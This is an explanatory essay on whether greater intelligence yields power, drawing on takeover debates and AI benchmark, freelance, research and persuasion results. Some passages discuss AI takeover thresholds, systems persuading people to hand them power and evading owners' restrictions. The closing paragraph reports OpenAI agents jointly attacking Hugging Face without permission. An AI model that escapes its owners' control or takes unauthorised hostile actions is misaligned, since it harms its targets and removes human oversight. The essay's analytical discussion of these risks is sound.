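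In the conversation that Vinding was answering, one participant argued that better technology increases the advantage of being more intelligent than one's competitors, which would make a rapid AI takeover more likely over time. Vinding thought a takeover could instead become less likely as technology spreads, because an AI's rivals also become more capable, the AI has more to master before it can overtake them, and people learn more about the risks.

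### What limits the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a way to make the dispute more precise. He borrowed the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. He argued that we should likewise ask how much extra intelligence helps with a particular task and what else is in short supply.

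He named five things that can limit the benefit:

- The outside world has its own speed, so cells take time to grow and experiments take time to run.
- Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but few results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very intelligent forecaster cannot see far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and institutions.
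- Physical laws cannot be broken.

A simple formula describes the first of these. If thinking takes a share p of a project's time and an AI thinks s times as fast as people do, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − p + p/s).

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
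| 98% | 8.5 | 34 | 48 |

If half of research time is spent waiting for experiments, faster thinking can at most double the pace. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers think 1,000 times as fast might speed up progress 50-fold, which in this model requires thinking to take up about 98 per cent of the time. He expected the researchers to choose smaller experiments that finished sooner, which could change that share. His guess is possible, but it depends on how well quick experiments can replace slow ones.

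Amodei expected clever systems to find ways around many limits over time, for example by replacing slow animal studies with laboratory methods. He estimated that biology produces about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that having many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. The formula does not contradict this, because it covers a single project, and Amodei thought researchers could pursue most such discoveries at the same time. His evidence for the higher rate was that a small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, and that many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR's natural form since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

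Unlike the other constraints on Amodei's list, those that people impose limit only an agent that respects them. Amodei assumed an AI that obeys the law and avoids harming people, and he acknowledged that without this assumption the discussion returns to the risks of AI. His list is therefore a better guide to how quickly a cooperative AI could cure diseases than to how much power a hostile one could take.

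In a footnote quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Amodei predicted that AI would probably help build better AI, but that other limits would reduce the effect. A participant objected that Amodei had mostly imagined very fast versions of top human experts and had given no reason why AI should stop at that level. This is a gap in his description of powerful AI, though a more intelligent system would still have to wait for cells to grow.

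Chollet has since given a different reason to expect limits. In March 2026 posts quoted on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, he describes intelligence as the efficiency with which a mind turns information into skill. He argues that efficiency has a maximum, so improving it is like making a ball rounder, and at some point further improvement hardly matters. He thinks clever humans are not quite at the maximum, and that people can use tools to get many of a machine's other advantages, such as perfect memory.

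Human test scores can't show how close people are to such a limit. Smith thinks we may be near it, and notes that daily life has changed little even though AI now solves mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. But slow adoption would also explain that, and little time has passed. He adds that AI could transform the economy without being much cleverer than a person, because people can run more copies of it by building more computers, and it can process far more data than any human team.

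### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide intelligence into capability and power. They use this distinction to argue that people will still have work to do and will remain in control. Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes their disagreement with forecasters of superintelligence as a dispute about one causal step, whether a more capable system will become more powerful. The forecasters assume it will, while Narayanan and Kapoor think this depends on institutions, incentives and rules.

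Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, and that they should. An AI cannot give itself legal authority or access to a power station by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that biology fixes human ability, because people become more capable by using tools, including AI. An advanced system should therefore be compared with a trained team using good software.

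From this, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They believe skilled forecasting teams are already close to the "irreducible error", the part of the outcome that nobody could predict from the available data. Scott Alexander replied that there is no reason to expect evolution to have made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed their premise, because they were comparing AI with trained teams that use modern tools, not with unaided humans.

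Their premise makes the human side stronger but does not show that it is near the limit. Only forecasting contests and experiments can show that. The persuasion claim is narrow enough that an AI could be better than people at ordinary argument or fundraising without refuting it. The distinction between capability and power does not depend on either prediction. If a system forecast elections better than any human team, it would still matter who controlled its access to money, equipment and people. But a system that could persuade or deceive the people who control its access would weaken the barrier between capability and power.

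### Copies, speed and permissions

Everyone in the studies of IQ and success had one body, thought at roughly human speed and had some legal rights, so those studies cannot measure how much each of these affects success. An AI could differ in all three respects, in ways that would increase or reduce its influence.

Amodei imagines millions of copies of a powerful AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at 10 times human speed would do as much thinking in a day as 10 million people, or 100 times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. This answers part of Grace's objection, which was about a single system competing with a society, but not all of it, because much of the Manhattan Project's work was physical construction. Grace argued that the outcome depends on the total amount of AI thinking and how much of it serves the AI's own goals. She judged that systems slightly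 more capable in total than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

Copies may also be worth less than the same number of different people, since they tend to make the same mistakes. If n advisers each make an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average error is:

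σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the estimates of a hundred advisers whose errors are independent reduces the typical error to a tenth of a single adviser's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging even a million advisers reduces it only to 71 per cent. Correlated errors therefore limit the benefit of asking many copies of an AI for the same judgment, but not the benefit of dividing a large job among them.

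Human groups also have trouble combining their efforts. Yudkowsky mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. He attributes the result partly to the slowness of human speech and expects machines to share information much faster. Kasparov's win shows that adding people does not always improve a group's decisions, but it is not direct evidence that AI copies would coordinate well. In Riedl and Rosas's experiment, groups of AI agents sometimes failed to coordinate.

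A lack of permissions could hold an AI back even if it had every advantage in speed and number. Grace observes that a person's power depends on whether others employ, pay, listen to or elect them. An AI may have no right to own property or vote, its wages may go to its owner, and people may distrust it because they cannot verify its goals. A very capable system could then greatly increase its owner's influence while gaining almost none itself.

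But people can grant permissions quickly, and they may have strong reasons to. Kalish argues that the pursuit of profit and the rivalry between the United States and China will help overcome barriers to using AI. Amodei's definition of powerful AI already includes internet access and the ability to order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, so he assumes that someone has agreed to this. Grace also warns that persuasive systems might talk people into handing them power. An estimate of an AI's influence therefore has to include what its owners will allow it to do and how well it can get around their restrictions, and human IQ scores don't help predict either.

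## AI systems: test scores and results in the world

People debating superhuman AI relied on human test scores because they had little other evidence. AI systems now have their own test scores, and since 2025 researchers have also tracked what these systems achieve in freelance projects, research, software development and conversation. Comparing the scores with these achievements shows how far high scores are matched by results in the world, at least for today's systems.

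### Whether AI benchmarks share a common factor

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how a set of benchmarks ranked the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

Several analyses have extracted the leading factor from such scores, much as psychologists extract g from human test scores, where it accounts for around 40 per cent of the variance. For AI systems, the leading factor accounts for about half of the variance in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and almost 70 per cent in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports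 75 per cent across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent across 19 models and five benchmarks.

The samples behind the higher share mix old and new models, and the old ones are worse at nearly everything. This wide range of ability raises the correlations between tests, which is the reverse of range restriction. Giving the same tests to six-year-olds and adults would have a similar effect. The higher share therefore doesn't mean that machines have a more general kind of intelligence than people do. Among the four models in Krakauer's most recent group, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.43. If scores varied three times as much across all models as among contemporaries, the formula from the hiring studies would turn 0.43 into 0.82, which is the average Krakauer found over the whole period. The match is only an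 illustration, because the two figures come from different sets of benchmarks and four models are very few.

Krakauer also found that the leading factor's share fell from 92 per cent among models released between early 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent in that most recent group. Models that reason at length before answering arrived in late 2024, and they may have improved on earlier models more in hard reasoning than in general knowledge.

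Researchers disagree about whether there is more than one factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation* reports up to three factors that exceed what chance would produce. The *ADELE technical blog* describes an earlier disagreement between a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found one. Epoch AI found a small second factor that was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, and Epoch AI named the factor "Claudiness".

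### Why one factor dominates

Model size may explain much of the common factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. When he accounted for size separately, that factor disappeared and narrower capabilities remained. Researchers have no comparable measure for people, so they cannot run an equivalent test to help settle the debate about g in humans.

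Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, success at very different tasks depends on a single ability, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. The second factor is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents and that alone did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries also suggests a contingent world.

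In the deep world, a high score on mathematics and coding would be a reason to expect a model to be good at running a company or winning an argument, even if nobody had trained it for either. In the contingent world, the score would give no such reason, and developers would have to train the model for each new skill.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Single benchmarks go out of date quickly. A test that separated models in 2022 is too easy for current ones, and old models would score zero on current tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. According to Epoch AI, it combines 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it, which predicts each score as follows:

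score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. With α = 2, a model scores 88 per cent if its capability is one unit higher than the difficulty and 12 per cent if it is one unit lower. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about seven scores per model.

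Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test. It has no natural zero, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that, as with IQ, the distance between scores depends on modelling assumptions, so a rise from 140 to 150 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. A system that excels in a narrow specialty can also get a low score. The index doesn't measure performance on tasks outside its benchmarks, even important ones, and developers can inflate a score by training for the tests.

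Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with the length of software tasks that models can complete, using models they had left out when fitting the relation. Capability explained 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of task length, a much closer fit than any between human test scores and success at work. But both measures consist largely of well-defined computer tasks, and both rise with release date, so the fit is weak evidence that capability predicts performance on less orderly work. The errors also differed between model families, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, and Google's Gemini models doing the reverse.

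### How long a task AI can complete

The task lengths come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record which ones a model completes. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The fitted curve has this form:

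chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's values for several models, with 95 per cent ranges in brackets:

| Model | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
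| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The right-hand column is more useful to an employer who wants to hand over work without checking it, because that requires a success rate above 50 per cent. For Opus 4.6, the curve implies a 90 per cent horizon of only about 18 minutes.

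The gap between the columns is also a clue to why models fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents have more trouble stringing actions together than with single steps. If that were the only reason models failed, and a model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, its 50 per cent horizon would be about three times as long as its 80 per cent horizon. In the table it is five to ten times as long, so some short tasks must be hard for models for reasons unrelated to length.

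The measure has become less precise as models have improved. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks, that researchers often guessed how long those would take a person, and that the best models already complete almost all the others. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable on this suite. The estimates also depend on which tasks are included. When METR (2026) revised the suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and the doubling time for horizons fell from 165 days to 131.

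In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially but that models were weaker where success required judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, which is much harder to do for a choice of research direction.

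Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this unevenness from machines, which they think will combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make. Their warning also covers failures, since an obvious blunder does not show that a system lacks outstanding abilities elsewhere. The blogger thezvi gives a recent example in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but often unable to work out what the user wanted. He was summarising users' reactions and his own, not a controlled test.

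### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work that clients have paid for. It has 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, says that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. Scale Labs reports 94.4 per cent agreement when three evaluators vote on each project.

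The best rate was 2.5 per cent when the index came out in late 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. With 240 projects, the top figure has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the rise is too large to be chance. Better models may not account for all of it. The newer ones also ran with better software, including a second agent that criticised the work, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50.

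The METR figures transfer poorly to freelance work, as Opus 4.6's results show. Its 50 per cent horizon on software tasks was about 12 hours, slightly longer than the median freelance project, yet it completed only 4.2 per cent of the projects. Project length doesn't seem to explain the failures, because the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that took professionals longer. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes.

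Most of these failures point to missing skills. Each agent had up to 24 hours, a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, and it didn't have to obtain access or win a client's trust. One missing skill was checking its own work. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the client had ordered was crude. An AI judge was little better at noticing such problems, and it overestimated the newest models' success by a factor of two to three.

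Agents may cost too much to use even for work they can do. If Fable 5 spent $50 on an average project, a third of its limit, each success would have cost about $316, more than the median project was worth. Brand and Burnham (2026) also caution in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and self-contained. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree on what they want and deal with their complaints, so even a 100 per cent success rate would not show that agents could do the whole job.

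### Running a shop

Running a shop is closer to the broad goal-achieving that benchmarks leave out, because the owner has to buy, price, sell and keep track of things for weeks. Vending-Bench, introduced by Andon Labs in 2025, simulates a vending machine business. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with more than twice as much money, on average, as the one person who tried the simulation. But every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered. The average doesn't show these failures, which could bankrupt a real shop.

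Anthropic and Andon Labs then let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. In the first phase, in 2025, Claude found suppliers and took customers' requests, but it lost money. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools for tracking costs and customers mostly stopped losing money, though people could still talk them into bad deals.

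The models and the tools changed together, so the improvement doesn't show whether the first shopkeeper lacked skill or equipment. Giving in to customers looks more like a lack of skill. Current models are much more capable than the ones that ran the shop. The customers were Anthropic employees, who enjoyed testing the shopkeeper.

### Research inside AI companies

AI companies use agents for their own research, which gives a better view of ordinary work than a test suite does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks on their own. The rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

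Fitting METR's curve to these figures, and treating the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks, gives a rough idea of the equivalent horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent horizon | about 55 minutes | about 2.4 hours |
| 80 per cent horizon | about 13 minutes | about 17 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, but from a far lower level. The 80 per cent horizon hardly moved, though it is less certain because it lies well outside the range of the two data points. Still, it agrees with Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research and that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts implied.

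The comparison is imperfect. METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check, while a colleague's request may depend on months of shared background. OpenAI's staff also choose what to delegate, and they may have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

Success varied greatly by task. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of a model, 35 per cent at launching a training run and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still had trouble with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a long time to correct. Researchers told OpenAI that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came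 mostly from people, though one doubted that this advantage would last long, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole projects, giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two projects are a small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of alternatives to their own work. But the failure fits the pattern in OpenAI's and METR's data. The agents had the computers and permission they needed but lacked the judgment to turn working code into a finding that experts would accept.

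Partial help can still greatly speed up research. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and that AI's role in research could account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Outsiders can't properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

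### More code than software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described the study in September 2026.

One possible reason is that coding is only part of the work. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, releases rise by 30 per cent when coding initially makes up about 36 per cent of the work. The rest would be deciding what to build, testing, reviewing and agreeing with colleagues. This calculation is only an illustration, because developers may also write more code for each release or start projects they never finish.

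Some of the remaining work needs skills that agents lack, but some depends on how firms organise it, which may take years to change. The flat downloads suggest that users' limited time for new programs is another constraint, however cheaply developers can make them.

### Persuading people

Older arguments that machines could be clever but ineffective have held up worst on social skill. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Because people gave real money, the donation result is stronger evidence of influence than a change in stated opinion would be.

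General capability may not be the main source of an AI system's persuasiveness. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than increasing the model's size. The methods worked largely by adding more factual claims to the conversation, but they also made those claims less accurate. A developer could therefore build an unusually persuasive system without leading on general benchmarks, as the contingent account of AI abilities would predict.

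These experiments measured persuasion among people who had agreed to take part and were already in a conversation. A canvasser's hardest task may be getting someone to listen at all. Someone must also give an AI system access to an audience, and people may respond differently once they know a machine is asking for their money. Permission and access are more likely than skill to limit influence here. The experiments also did not test whether AI could keep a person's trust over months or persuade someone with a strong reason to refuse.

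### Physical work

A language model can affect the physical world only through people or machines. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested its effect through people in a randomised trial with novices in a biology laboratory. Novices who had help from AI did not do significantly better on the main outcome than those without it. Few people in either group completed the whole sequence of tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

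The models dated from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer ones. The trial also doesn't show what caused the difficulty. The advice may have been poor, the novices may not have known what to ask, or the manual skill and ability to notice mistakes may come only with practice. Better models could give better advice and perhaps help novices who don't know what to ask.

Machines offer the other route, and their progress has been much slower than progress in text and code. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, meaning places not arranged for them. Self-driving cars are the exception, having reached mass deployment with promising early safety records. Roads are complex, but they have rules and markings that a stranger's kitchen lacks, and a car has fewer controls than a robot that tidies kitchens.

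### Revenue, adoption and discoveries

Despite these gaps between scores and results, what AI systems earn and produce is growing rapidly. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and customers do not pay such sums for test scores alone. OpenAI reports that its own median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September. In separate survey questions, researchers said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep their agents for three months. These researchers work for the company that makes the product, but their answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents are useful only on tests.

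AI has also produced results in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in a form that software can verify, though it warned that the unverified ones could contain errors. A difference in the tasks helps reconcile these papers with the two rejected research projects. A mathematician can give a model a precise question and trust a verified answer, while an open-ended project requires someone to decide which question is worth asking.

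Firms' use of AI agents has grown faster than the measured benefits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent. Firms may be slow to reorganise, or agents may need too much supervision to save money. The survey can't separate these explanations. If slow reorganisation is the main cause, profits should rise even without better models.

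### The influence of a model and of its owner

OpenAI receives the revenue from its models, so a more capable model first increases the influence of the firm that controls it. A clever employee, by contrast, keeps their own salary, contacts and reputation.

Capability does not fully determine the firm's influence either. According to Ho and colleagues, the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another on a scale on which the leading models gained 0.55 units a year, so the best was less than five months of progress ahead of the tenth. When models are this close, brand, computing power, customers and political connections can determine which firm grows fastest, much as other traits help determine who does best at a firm that hires only high scorers. All the leading firms might still owe their position to having a capable model.

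Owners also have limited control over their agents. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together, without permission, to attack the AI company Hugging Face. The skills that make agents useful for long computer tasks may also make it harder for an owner to enforce restrictions on them. Benchmark scores and sales figures don't measure what agents can do when nobody has authorised them and someone is trying to stop them, so researchers would have to test that separately.
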